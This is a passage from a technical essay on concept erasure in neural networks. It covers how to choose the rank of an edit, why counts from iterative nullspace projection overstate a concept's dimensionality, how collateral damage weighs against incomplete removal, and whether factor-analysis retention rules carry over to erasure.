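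### When the number of factors isn't the rank

Suslik and colleagues also choose a number of factors, k, but to remove knowledge. Their method approximates a matrix of word embeddings as ZY, where the k columns of Z are shared directions and Y contains the amount of each direction in each embedding. It keeps only the largest 1% of each direction's entries in Y, so each direction applies to a small group of words.

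They tried 100, 200 and 300 factors on 11 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-it and inspected the results. They chose 100, which gave coherent directions without splitting the vocabulary into too many fragments. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose embeddings are about 1.8 times as wide, they doubled the number to 200 without repeating the comparison.

Very few of these factors became candidates for removal, on average 1.7 per concept in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama. To pass the filter, a factor had to be at least about twice as strong in words specific to the concept as in neutral words, and a language model had to judge that its words matched the concept. Extracting too many factors is therefore less risky here than removing too many directions, because factors that fail the filter stay in the embeddings. The main risk is that a concept is split across several factors and some of them fail the filter.

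The method uses the same k when it factorises activations inside the network, separately for each layer. This yields many more candidates, an average of 28 per concept in Gemma and 90 in Llama, judging by the words that activate each factor most strongly. The number of factors extracted is therefore a poor guide to how much the edit removes.

### Keeping the choice honest

One objection to choosing the rank by purpose is that it makes results easy to manipulate. A researcher could report the biographies edit with 718 dimensions removed to make the removal look thorough, or the one with 418 to make the damage look low. In causal probing, a researcher could keep raising the rank until the network failed and then conclude that it relied on the concept.

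Combining removal and damage into one score doesn't solve this. Saha and colleagues propose such a score, based on attack success and FID. Under their formula, raising attack success from 4% to 24% lowers the score from 0.42 to 0.40, about as much as raising FID from 14.2 to 19. A developer removing illegal content would probably want to weight the two measures very differently.

A better answer is to state the goal, the metric and the threshold before making the edit, along with the type of probe, the abilities to preserve, the largest acceptable loss and the ranks to try. Preacher and colleagues similarly advise psychologists to identify a few plausible numbers of factors before collecting data. The editor should then choose the rank using one set of examples and report the results on another. Suslik and colleagues did this for most of their settings, tuning them on half of the questions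 about each concept and testing on the other half, but they chose the number of factors by inspection.

Suppose an editor working with the biographies had required a gender accuracy of at most 56% and a profession accuracy of at least 70%. No rank in the table meets both conditions, so the editor would have to report that the edit had failed or try another method. Without a threshold set in advance, the editor could easily choose to remove 518 dimensions, which gives 59.7% for gender and 70.1% for profession, and then set the gender limit at 60% to fit the result.

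## Whether the number of removed directions measures the size of the concept

The number of directions that iterative erasure deletes before a refitted probe fails depends on the concept, but also on the probe, the stopping rule and the coordinates of the activations. It can exceed the guarding rank even with unlimited data. Some researchers still treat this count as the number of dimensions the concept occupies in the network, so they consider a concept that takes fifty deletions larger, or more widely distributed, than one that takes two.

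### Counting dimensions in video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied how models trained on video represent motion. They used a close variant of iterative nullspace projection, removing directions until a refitted probe performed close to chance. This took about 20 directions for a probe that distinguished physically possible events from impossible ones. For a ball's direction of motion, it took 40 to 50, rising to 80 near the output. They concluded that the models distribute direction of motion over many dimensions rather than storing it as a compact variable, as a physics engine would.

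Joseph and colleagues also had evidence that doesn't depend on the number of directions removed. Individual units in the model V-JEPA 2 responded most strongly to particular directions of motion, and together these directions covered the full circle. In a steering experiment, they edited activations so that a separate probe, trained on other videos, would predict that every ball was moving at 90°. The probe's average error was 82.9° before the edit. It stayed above 50° when the edit used one to five of the original probes and fell to 11.9° when it used 20.

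The count varies within the study. Each direction probe predicts a sine and a cosine, so each round removes two dimensions. An appendix lists 136 dimensions, or 68 probes, for direction at layer 8 of one V-JEPA 2 model. The steering experiment, which fitted its probes to 240 videos, found only 25 probes at the same layer. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) applied the method to possible and impossible events in a different video model and found only two or three directions. Alam first compressed the activations from 768 dimensions to 64, and the first probe was only 70.1% accurate, so the difference may have little to do with how the two models represent physics.

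All these counts are above the guarding rank. Possible and impossible events form two classes, so deleting one dimension is enough for linear guardedness. For direction, the cross-covariance matrix has two columns, one for the sine and one for the cosine, so deleting at most two dimensions prevents any linear probe from predicting them with a lower squared error than a constant guess. Even if the eight directions in the dataset are treated as separate classes, deleting seven dimensions is enough.

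### One concept with two different counts

Jin and colleagues explain this kind of gap with an example in which the size of the concept is known. Let S and N be independent normal variables with variance 1. The label is the sign of S (1 or −1), and N is unrelated variation. A network could store S and N as (S, N) or as (S + N, N). Both forms contain the same information, because subtracting the second coordinate of (S + N, N) from the first recovers S.

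With (S, N), the best least-squares probe has weights along (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves only N, so the procedure ends after one round.

With (S + N, N), the best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. This has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and its covariance with the label is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. A new linear probe can therefore still predict

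(2/π)/5 ≈ 12.7%

of the label's variance, compared with 63.7% before the edit. Guessing the label from the sign of S + 2N would be right about 65% of the time. A second round deletes (1, 1) and leaves nothing, not even N. Deleting (1, 0) at the start would have removed the label and preserved N.

Jin and colleagues distinguish several quantities that researchers might call the dimension of a concept. The table gives their values in this example.

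| Quantity | Meaning | (S, N) | (S + N, N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Number of unobserved variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Fewest linear combinations of the activation that hold everything it reveals about the label | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-covariance rank | Number of independent columns in the matrix C | 1 | 1 |
| Guarding rank | Smallest rank of any edit that meets the stated standard | 1 | 1 |
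| Stopping count | Rounds completed before the stopping rule ends the procedure | 1 | 2 |
| Cumulative edit rank | Rank of the total change that all the rounds make together | 1 | 2 |

Only the stopping count and the cumulative edit rank change, because they depend on the procedure. The other quantities can also differ from each other. If the label recorded whether S was far from zero on either side, the generating and sufficient dimensions would still be one. But both classes would have the same mean, so the cross-covariance rank and the guarding rank for linear probes would be zero.

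The count changes because recoding the activations affects probe weights and movements differently. Increasing S by one moves the activation by (1, 0) in both versions, but the probe's weights change from (1, 0) to (1, −1). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no rule can convert probe weights into directions of movement consistently under every invertible change of coordinates. The conversion requires a way of measuring lengths and angles. Iterative erasure makes this conversion implicitly when it deletes the direction of the probe's weights from the activations.

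Jin and colleagues prove the result for activations of the form (S + aN, N). The count is one if a = 0 and two for any other value of a, both for least squares and for ridge regression, which penalises large weights. With least squares, the share of the label's variance that remains predictable after one round is

(2/π) · a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²).

This is largest when a is 1 or −1, so the remainder never exceeds 12.7% in this example. When a is 0.25, the remainder is only 3.3%, and a practical stopping rule might well end the procedure after one round. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that going from one to two can have little practical effect.

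### More outputs and limited samples

The same problem arises with probes that predict several numbers at once, like those for the direction of motion. With two outputs, S and N each consist of two numbers, so the activation (S + aN, N) has four. The guarding rank is two. Jin and colleagues prove that the procedure removes two dimensions in one round if a = 0. For any other value of a, it takes two rounds and removes all four.

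To see whether this happens with limited data, they simulated samples of random angles, with S as the sine and cosine. They copied the video study's probe, published training settings and stopping rule. Under that rule, a round counts only if the probe predicts at least 10% of the variance and has an average error of at most 80°. With 4,000 examples and a = 0, none of the 20 runs completed a second round. For each of five values of a between 0.5 and 2, all 20 runs completed at least two rounds.

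With a = 0.25, every run stopped after one round. The probe now predicts S itself instead of its sign, so the factor 2/π drops out of the formula above. The formula then gives a remainder of 5% for a = 0.25, which is below the threshold and explains why those runs stopped, but 14% for a = 0.5 and 20% for a = 1. The average remainder in the runs with a = 1 was 19.5%.

The runs with a = 1 also continued for much longer than the theorem would suggest. They completed 5.75 rounds on average, and two were still going at the limit of eight. The video study converts rounds into dimensions by doubling them, which would give 11.5 dimensions in a space that has only four. By the end, the combined edit had rank four, but the edited activations still occupied about two dimensions. (The rank of an edit equals the number of dimensions it deletes only if the combined edit is a projection, and here it wasn't.)

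The extra rounds probably come from how the probes learn. Each new probe starts with random weights, and training hardly changes them along directions in which the activations no longer vary. The probe's directions then partly consist of directions that earlier rounds deleted, so removing them only weakens the concept. This could have inflated the counts in the video study too, but the simulation can't show by how much. Sampling error can also add rounds. With 500 examples, nine of the 20 runs completed a second round even when a = 0.

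The gap between the number of removed directions and the concept's guarding rank can grow with the width of the layer. In a calculation without sampling error, Jin and colleagues deleted one direction at a time from eight-dimensional activations, for a concept with a guarding rank of two. This removed two directions in the original coordinates, but all eight after each of 50 random changes of coordinates that stretched some directions three times as much as others.

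### Whether the coordinates of a real network matter

Jin and colleagues also tested activations from V-JEPA 2, using photographs labelled by whether a hand was touching an object. They recoded the activations with five invertible maps that each stretched some directions ten times as much as others. Before any deletions, a new probe had an AUC of 0.822 in every version. After ten deletions, the AUC was 0.665 in the original coordinates and averaged 0.776 in the recoded versions. The recoded version had the higher AUC in all 25 comparisons, across five maps and five data splits. In a related test, 20 rotations, which preserve lengths and angles, made no difference.

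This is good evidence that stretching the activations affects how quickly iterative erasure removes a concept from real data. It doesn't give a corrected count for the video study, because Jin and colleagues tested hand contact rather than the direction of motion.

Recoding activations matters partly because a trained network has more than one possible set of coordinates. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted invertible maps into trained image classifiers and adjusted the next layer's weights to undo them. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between activations changed by an average of 0.13 on a set of handwritten digits. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different stopping counts.

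Some layers allow less freedom than this. Yao and colleagues show that in standard attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, a matching change to the key vectors can cancel any invertible change to the query vectors. That change doesn't affect the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer in a transformer. One could reasonably argue that angles in the residual stream are meaningful and that researchers should count directions in the network's own coordinates.

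This defence answers the objection about recoding, but the count still doesn't measure the size of the concept. If a network's own coordinates are (S + N, N), the stopping count is two and the guarding rank is one, even without recoding.

### Choosing a metric

The count no longer depends on the coordinates if the analyst chooses a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and converts it whenever the coordinates change. Jin and colleagues prove that every round in one set of coordinates then corresponds to the same round in the other. The analyst has to fix the metric before the first edit and convert the probe and any penalty on its weights in the same way.

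One such metric comes from the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, using it turns (S + N, N) into (N, N) in one round, which removes the label and preserves N. With two classes and an unpenalised least-squares probe, that first round makes the same edit as LEACE.

The choice of metric makes a large difference on real activations. On the hand photographs, one deletion using a covariance-based metric left an AUC of 0.586, about the same as ten deletions using ordinary angles (0.598). The advantage was smaller on video frames from just before and during a touch, where one covariance-based deletion left an AUC of 0.811 and ten ordinary-angle deletions left 0.778.

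However, getting the same count in all coordinates doesn't show that the metric is right. An analyst could take the ordinary angles in the (S + N, N) version and carry them over to (S, N). The count would then be two in both versions, whereas the covariance metric gives one in both. The covariance matrix also depends on which inputs the analyst collects. With limited data, analysts often adjust the estimated matrix to make it more stable, but after the usual adjustments, the matrices for different coordinates no longer correspond exactly.

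Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, derive a different metric from a network's activations to test how well its basic units can be distinguished. Another metric, the causal inner product, is meant to put concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. Lee and colleagues report that the evidence for it weakened after researchers observed that even random concepts are nearly at right angles in a high-dimensional space.

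### Scaling and rotation in factor analysis

Factor analysts have a similar problem when they use principal components. Suppose two test scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5. The first component explains 75% of the total variance. Multiplying one score by ten raises this to 99%. A rule that keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance would keep two components before the change and one after it. Researchers can avoid this by giving every variable the same variance before the analysis, and according to *High Dimensional Semiparametric Scale-Invariant Principal Component Analysis* (2014), much of the work described as ordinary principal component analysis does so.

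The common factor model is less sensitive to scaling. Multiplying a variable by ten multiplies its loadings by ten and leaves Ψ diagonal, so the number of factors doesn't change. Mixing variables can change that number. If a researcher replaces the first score with the sum of the first two, the new variables share some item-specific variance, and the model may need another factor to explain it. Psychologists seldom have a reason to mix scores this way because each score already has a meaning. The individual coordinates of an activation often don't, so it is harder to justify choosing one set of coordinates over another.

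Rotating the factors doesn't change their number. Similarly, an invertible change of the activations' coordinates doesn't change the cross-covariance rank or the guarding rank, so either rank is a closer counterpart to the number of factors than the stopping count is.

### What a count can still establish

A stopping count still accurately describes a declared procedure. If researchers report the probe, coordinates, metric, sample and stopping rule, others can tell how large an edit the same steps would produce. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), for example, finds that a language model's representation of a task stays between 60 and 70 dimensions across a range of prompts and sample sizes, but it doesn't present this as the single true rank, because the number depends on the estimator and on a 98% threshold.

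Guardedness achieved in the network's own coordinates also remains valid. If no linear probe can read a concept from the edited activations, an invertible linear recoding won't make it readable, because any probe that worked on the recoded activations would have an equivalent that worked on the edited activations before recoding. Ravfogel, who led the work that introduced iterative nullspace projection, accepts in an online discussion that the method can find a subspace very different from the one that generated the data, but he considers it effective in practice.

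Jin and colleagues also accept the video study's tuning and steering results as evidence about V-JEPA 2 in its own coordinates. But the steering experiment moved activations only along directions taken from probe weights, so it doesn't show that changing the direction of motion requires dozens of dimensions. A researcher could instead shift each activation by the mean activation for the target direction of motion minus the mean for the ball's actual direction. This should move the average output of any accurate linear probe to the target. With eight directions of motion, these shifts span at most seven dimensions.

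## Which error costs more, collateral damage or incomplete removal

An editor who relies on a stopping count may delete dozens of dimensions when removing the concept required deleting only one. Psychologists unsure how many factors to extract usually prefer too many to too few, because extra factors do less harm in most simulations. Nobody seems to have tested whether this advice applies to concept erasure, so the argument below is an inference from what each procedure does with the dimensions it selects.

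### Why half of the psychologists' advice reverses

A psychologist can ignore a surplus factor, but an editor who deletes a surplus dimension loses whatever else the network stored in it. The advice to err toward too many factors therefore reverses when the aim is to preserve other information, and removing too few dimensions is safer.

If a subspace contains all of a concept's dimensions, deleting any larger subspace that includes it removes the concept just as thoroughly. Deleting too small a subspace leaves part of the concept behind, so an editor who cared only about removal would rather delete too many dimensions than too few.

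Even the half that survives gives weak protection in practice, because it assumes that the larger subspace really contains the concept. Editors estimate directions from noisy samples, so the true direction usually lies partly outside the subspace they delete. Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, calculated how much surplus deletions help in that situation. In their model, two groups of activations differ by a shift in one unknown direction, and the noise is equally strong in every direction. The best possible edit that deletes k dimensions leaves an expected share of the squared shift equal to

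(d − k) · E[1/(d + 2J)],

where J is a Poisson variable with mean κ/2, and κ is the strength of the shift in the sample relative to the noise. The second factor doesn't depend on k, so each deletion after the first removes only 1/(d − 1) of what the first one left.

Suppose the layer has 64 dimensions and the signal-to-noise ratio is one per pair of measurements. With 63 pairs, deleting the estimated direction leaves half the squared shift. To reduce that to a quarter, the editor can collect 127 more pairs or delete 32 more dimensions, which is half the layer.

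Surplus deletions also remove everything else at the same rate. If the editor picks the extra directions at random, each one removes, on average, 1/(d − 1) of what the first deletion left of an unrelated concept. Deletions after the first therefore do little more than shrink the whole activation. Real noise isn't equally strong in every direction, so a well-chosen second direction can do better, but an editor shouldn't count on it.

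### How much damage a deletion does

Let v be a unit vector that represents an unrelated concept in a d-dimensional space. The squared components of v along any d perpendicular axes add up to one. If the axes point in random directions, each component contributes 1/d on average, so deleting k of these dimensions removes an average of k/d of v's squared length.

If the editor instead deletes one direction whose cosine with v is ρ, v loses a fraction ρ² of its squared length. The table compares the two kinds of loss in a layer of width 768, as in BERT.

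| Cosine between the deleted direction and the other concept | Squared length the other concept loses | Random dimensions with the same average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 8 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 69 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 192 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 376 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 622 |

Deleting one direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with another concept's direction damages that concept as much as deleting 192 random dimensions. The rank of an edit is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless we also know what the deleted directions overlap with.

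By the first formula, deleting k random dimensions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations should leave an average cosine of about √(1 − k/768) between the original and edited activations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured 0.97 for 41 dimensions and 0.83 for 240, which matches the formula. But when they deleted 41 directions by mean projection to remove grammatical dependency, the cosine was also 0.83, so those directions shortened the activations about as much as 240 random ones would have. Part of that loss is the dependency information itself rather than collateral damage.

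### What the extra rounds of iterative removal do

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested whether surplus deletions affect the concept specifically. In the earlier experiment on GloVe word vectors, one mean projection followed by random deletions brought the vectors almost as close to human judgements of word similarity as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection did. Most of the iterative method's improvement came between the 8th and 14th rounds, after gender had already become barely detectable to a linear classifier.

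Replacing the last 27 of 35 iterative rounds with random deletions barely changed the agreement (0.486, compared with 0.489). Even 35 random deletions alone raised it from 0.373 to 0.447, so the improvement does not show that gender was thoroughly removed.

The extra rounds also changed which words were close to each other. The table shows how many of the three nearest neighbours changed for 40 random words and 22 given names. It also shows scores on three association tests, which measure whether stereotyped words are closer to names of the matching gender. A score of zero means no association.

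| | One mean projection | 35 iterative rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours changed, random words (of 120) | 8 | 43 |
| Neighbours changed, given names (of 66) | 24 | 56 |
| First association test | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| Second association test | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| Third association test | 0.110 | −0.310 |

The iterative method scored better than mean projection alone on the first two association tests. But mean projection plus 34 random deletions matched the iterative method's average score on the first test and was only slightly worse on the second. On the third, where the iterative method had overshot and created an association in the opposite direction, the combination scored close to zero. Random deletions alone mostly made the scores slightly worse. One deletion aimed at gender was necessary, but there is no good evidence that the iterative method's later rounds removed any more gender information.

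Haghighatkhah and colleagues weighted these random directions toward those along which the vectors vary a lot. Their random deletions therefore removed more of each vector than the fraction k/d expected for uniformly random directions.

### Amnesic probing and its random control

Removing too many dimensions causes a different problem when researchers use an edit to find out what a network relies on. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced, removes a property and measures how much worse the network performs. It uses the two controls described earlier. Removing the same number of random directions tests whether the number of directions removed explains the damage, and restoring the correct labels tests whether the edit removed anything besides the property.

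Iterative nullspace projection did badly on both controls when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT. For two of the three properties, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the selected ones. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and deleting that many random directions reduced performance by less than half a percentage point.

The table shows how well BERT predicted words after these edits. Its accuracy was 94.1% before any edit.

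| | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| After LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Labels restored, iterative | 87.1 | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| Labels restored, mean projection | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Labels restored, LEACE | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels and retraining improves accuracy by three to four points even without an edit, so full recovery after an edit would mean about 97% accuracy. By that standard, the labels and retraining made up for nearly everything the two small edits removed, but left accuracy about ten points short after the iterative edit for dependency.

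The small edits still leave some doubt about how much BERT relies on each property. Removing dependency information led to a drop of 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE, even though both methods deleted the same number of directions and a refitted probe scored 14.3% after either one. The difference probably comes from where each edit puts the activations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report results from a single run, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for measuring reliance precisely.

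### When random deletions are too weak a comparison

The random control can also fail at low rank. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their data, the second sentence replaces a phrase in the first with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. "Anna ate an apple" implies "Anna ate fruit", but "Anna didn't eat an apple" doesn't imply "Anna didn't eat fruit". Whether the second sentence follows depends on only two features, the relation between the phrases and whether the context reverses the direction of inference.

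A model that depends on these features should fail when they are removed. The table shows the results for one RoBERTa model after iterative nullspace projection.

| Removed property | Probe before | Probe after | Task before | Task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6% | 40.2% | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| Type of context | 87.7% | 41.4% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Both features combined | 64.5% | 20.5% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
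| The correct answer itself | 78.1% | 40.6% | 79.8% | 78.2% |

Even removing the correct answer substantially reduced accuracy in only one of the five models tested. That model lost 16.5 points, and a refitted probe could still recover the answer from it 57.9% of the time.

Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the edits removed too little from a highly redundant activation. This would make incomplete removal the more serious error, since a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use a feature. But they also describe the final classifier as linear, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. If a linear classifier still gives the right answer 78.2% of the time, the answer must still be linearly readable. Either the refitted probe missed this linearly readable information, or the classifier isn't linear. The second is plausible because RoBERTa's standard classifier includes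 a nonlinear step.

In the same models, deleting a small number of random directions never affected performance. This is consistent with the first damage formula, by which deleting 20 random dimensions from RoBERTa-large's 1,024-dimensional layers removes only about 2% of any direction's squared length. The random control is informative only at intermediate ranks. When the rank is this low, almost any drop in performance will exceed the control, while at ranks close to the full width, random deletions destroy everything, so deleting a property cannot do more damage than the control.

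Passing a random-direction control doesn't prove that the network uses the property, because the deleted concept direction may overlap with other useful concepts much more than a random direction does. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used a stricter comparison, choosing random directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the probe's direction. Removing a different concept at the same rank might be a still better control, since its direction would probably overlap with other concepts to a similar extent.

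Rozanova and colleagues tried the opposite edit, keeping only the directions found by the probes and deleting the rest. As they added directions, performance rose much faster with directions for the correct answer than with random ones, but hardly any faster with directions for the type of context. This test is more sensitive when a concept has few dimensions, but its results are meaningful only when compared with random directions, because performance always rises eventually as more of the activation returns.

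### Two features on one axis

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) isolated the effect of overlap in small networks where they knew every feature's direction. Each network compresses 16 features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. In 30 of the networks, features A and B point in exactly opposite directions (ρ = −1), so deleting B's direction should also remove all of A.

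| Edit | How well the output detects B (AUC) | Error in reconstructing A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train only the output stage to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both erasure methods removed B and more than doubled the error for A. Given how often A occurs and how large it is, always outputting zero for A would give an error of about 0.0413, so after either edit the network reconstructed A worse than if it had ignored its input.

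Suppressing B at the output avoided this damage but left B in the hidden numbers. Resetting a single parameter to its earlier value brought B's detection score back to 0.820. In this network, an editor who acts only on the hidden numbers can't avoid both errors. Less extreme overlaps allow a compromise. Samanta and colleagues prove that a linear edit can remove B and leave A untouched if |ρ| is below 1, but it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.15 at a cosine of 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.9.

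The researchers made the directions opposite in these networks, so the result doesn't show how common such overlaps are. When they let the networks learn their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs. That share rose to 48% when the data made A and B least likely to occur together. An editor should therefore be particularly careful with concepts that rarely appear together, though nobody has yet confirmed this pattern in a large model.

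### Whether real networks tolerate surplus deletions

Supporters of exhaustive removal can reply that large networks have surplus dimensions. The random controls in Elazar and colleagues' experiment partly support this.

| Random directions deleted (of 768) | Average squared length lost | Word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3% | 93.9% |
| 133 | 17% | 92.6% |
| 264 | 34% | 89.7% |
| 585 | 76% | 56.5% |
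| 738 | 96% | 12.3% |

BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any deletions, and losing a third of the squared length lowered that by only four or five points. A simple calculation gives a similar curve. Suppose two equally common classes have means four standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction. The best linear probe is right 97.7% of the time. Deleting 264 random dimensions typically reduces this to about 94.7%, and deleting 738 reduces it to about 65%. When a signal is strong, accuracy falls slowly at first because the classes are still well separated after some of the signal is lost.

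Deleting dimensions does more damage to weak signals. If the means are one standard deviation apart, deleting 264 dimensions lowers accuracy from 69.1% to 65.7%. This removes 18% of the probe's advantage over guessing, compared with 6% for the strong signal. A network could therefore keep its score on a broad test while losing more of its subtler abilities.

Networks may also tolerate random deletions because they use few of their dimensions heavily. *SPACE* (2026), which removes concepts from models that process both images and text, found that 49 of 4,096 directions contained 95% of the variance in the features it was meant to retain. If all the useful information lay in those 49 directions, deleting 1,000 random dimensions of the 4,096 would weaken the signal but almost certainly wouldn't erase any distinction, because the 49 directions would still be linearly independent.

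But the same concentration makes deleting a concept more dangerous. A direction inside the crowded 49-dimensional subspace overlaps with the other concepts there much more than a random direction does. Deleting it would remove, on average, 1/49 of the squared length of one of those concepts, as much as deleting 84 random dimensions from the full layer. The surplus directions in a real edit come from probes trained on real activations, so they are more likely than random directions to fall in the crowded subspace.

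Overall accuracy can hide this damage too. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues broke down BERT's word predictions after removing coarse part of speech. The iterative edit lowered accuracy by 21.7 points on prepositions and similar words, 16.2 on nouns and 9.6 on verbs. Mean projection lowered it by 5.1 points on nouns and did not lower it on the other two. Some of these categories seem to contain only a few dozen words, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the larger, iterative edit clearly affected more kinds of words.

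Real networks tolerate a moderate number of random deletions, which weakly supports removing extra concept directions but doesn't support removing most of a layer.

### How the costs differ between uses

For privacy, incomplete removal is usually the worse error. Once a hospital publishes edited activations, it can't take them back, and anyone can train a new probe on them. If the hospital keeps the original activations, it can repair collateral damage by making a better edit for its own use. But deleting more linear directions is often the wrong way to guard against a determined attacker. In one of Samanta and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe could barely detect feature B after further training, scoring 0.508, but a more flexible probe still scored 0.718. So the editor needs to test against the strongest probe an attacker might use.

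When the goal is fairness, both errors can harm the same people, because an edit that reduces gender bias in a hiring system may also make the system worse at recognising qualifications. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' results on biographies give some support to larger edits. On BERT activations, 300 iterative rounds reduced the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession by 64.3%, while one mean projection for each of the 28 professions reduced it by 52.2%. Accuracy was almost the same (74.7% with the iterative rounds and 75.2% with the mean projections), so an employer could reasonably choose the larger edit.

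The iterative method's advantage on BERT didn't hold for other inputs. When the classifier used averaged word vectors, mean projection reduced the gap by 49.5% and the iterative method by 43.4%, and mean projection was also two points more accurate. When it used word counts, the reductions were 99.4% and 35%, respectively. Haghighatkhah and colleagues don't report a random control for the biographies, so the iterative method's advantage on BERT could have come partly from reducing the number of dimensions.

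If the editor knows the legitimate task in advance, they can protect it directly. Holstege and colleagues use an oblique projection that removes the activations' covariance with the concept while leaving their covariance with the task label unchanged. This is better than trading one error against the other by changing the number of dimensions removed, but it becomes unstable when the concept and task directions nearly coincide, as Samanta and colleagues' bound implies.

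In causal testing, neither error is safe. Incomplete removal can make a researcher conclude that a network doesn't use a concept when it does, and collateral damage can lead to the opposite mistake. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scores edits on both. Completeness measures how thoroughly an edit changes the target concept, and selectivity measures how little it changes other concepts. The paper combines the two scores using their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

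Tests of the scores on BERT used the grammatical number of a sentence's subject as the target concept and the number of another noun as the concept to preserve. No method was reliable at every layer. Methods that delete a concept did much worse than methods that change its value, such as from singular to plural. A researcher who wants to know whether a network uses a concept may therefore learn more by changing its value than by refining the choice of how many dimensions to remove.

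The combined score also penalizes collateral damage less than incomplete removal. Suppose each concept has two values and, before the edit, the probes assign a probability of 1 to one value of each concept. An edit that does nothing has a completeness of 0 and a selectivity of 1, so it scores 0. An edit that deletes the entire activation, leaving the probes at even odds, has a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. Both edits are equally useless for causal testing.

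For general-purpose models, collateral damage is usually the worse error. Developers can check for a leftover concept by refitting a few probes, but they can't test every ability users might need. They can't protect every concept in advance either, so it makes sense to delete few directions and choose them carefully.

Work on image generators suggests that choosing directions carefully helps even when the number removed stays the same. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* compares two edits that each remove one direction for the cartoon dog Snoopy. The first uses Snoopy's own direction, and the second gives less weight to whatever Snoopy shares with retained concepts. The second edit changed images of Mickey Mouse and dogs less (FIDs of 4.43 versus 5.72 for Mickey and 1.95 versus 2.32 for dogs), and it removed Snoopy slightly more thoroughly. However, when the researchers erased Snoopy and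 Mickey together, the second edit removed Mickey less thoroughly than the first did.

*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also attributes much of the collateral damage in image generators to overlapping features. Its method temporarily switches off the features for nudity, finds the harmless features that change most, and removes only the part of the nudity direction at right angles to those harmless features. The number of exposed body parts detected in test images fell from 646 to 5, while a score for how well ordinary images matched their prompts barely changed (from 31.34 to 31.33).

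The preference for small edits is weaker when the unwanted concept is dangerous. A developer removing instructions for making a weapon could reasonably accept some damage to related chemistry knowledge. The same loss would be much harder to justify if the concept were a cartoon character.

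## Whether rules for counting factors can choose the rank of an edit

Most psychologists use a fixed retention rule to choose how many factors to keep, rather than weighing the harms of keeping too many or too few in each case. A similar rule would save someone editing a network from trying dozens of ranks, but no published study appears to have used one to choose the rank of a concept-erasure edit. Parallel analysis, the best of these rules, could be the basis of a procedure for concepts with many classes. It would help little with two-class concepts, which include most of the disputed cases, because they leave almost no choice of rank.

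### How the rules work

Most retention rules start from the correlation matrix of the measured variables. A principal component analysis of this matrix gives one eigenvalue per component, equal to the variance that component explains. Each variable contributes a variance of 1, so with six variables the eigenvalues add up to six. The table shows an invented example.

| Component | Eigenvalue | Threshold from random data | Above one? | Above the threshold? |
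|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.45 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.12 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.25 | – | No | – |
| 5 | 0.12 | – | No | – |
| 6 | 0.08 | – | No | – |

**Eigenvalue above one.** Kaiser's rule, from 1960, keeps every component that explains more variance than a single variable does. Here it keeps three. The rule makes sense for a whole population, where unrelated variables have eigenvalues of exactly one. In a sample, chance correlations push about half of these eigenvalues above one. *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) gives their approximate range as (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of variables divided by the number of people. Even with 25 people per variable, the eigenvalues run from 0.64 to 1.44. On the 768 coordinates of a BERT layer, Kaiser's rule would keep hundreds of components even if the data were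 pure noise.

In Cattell's scree test, you plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keep those before the curve flattens into a straight line. In the example, the last three eigenvalues are small and close together, so most people would keep the first three. The test depends on judgement, and many real curves have several bends or none.

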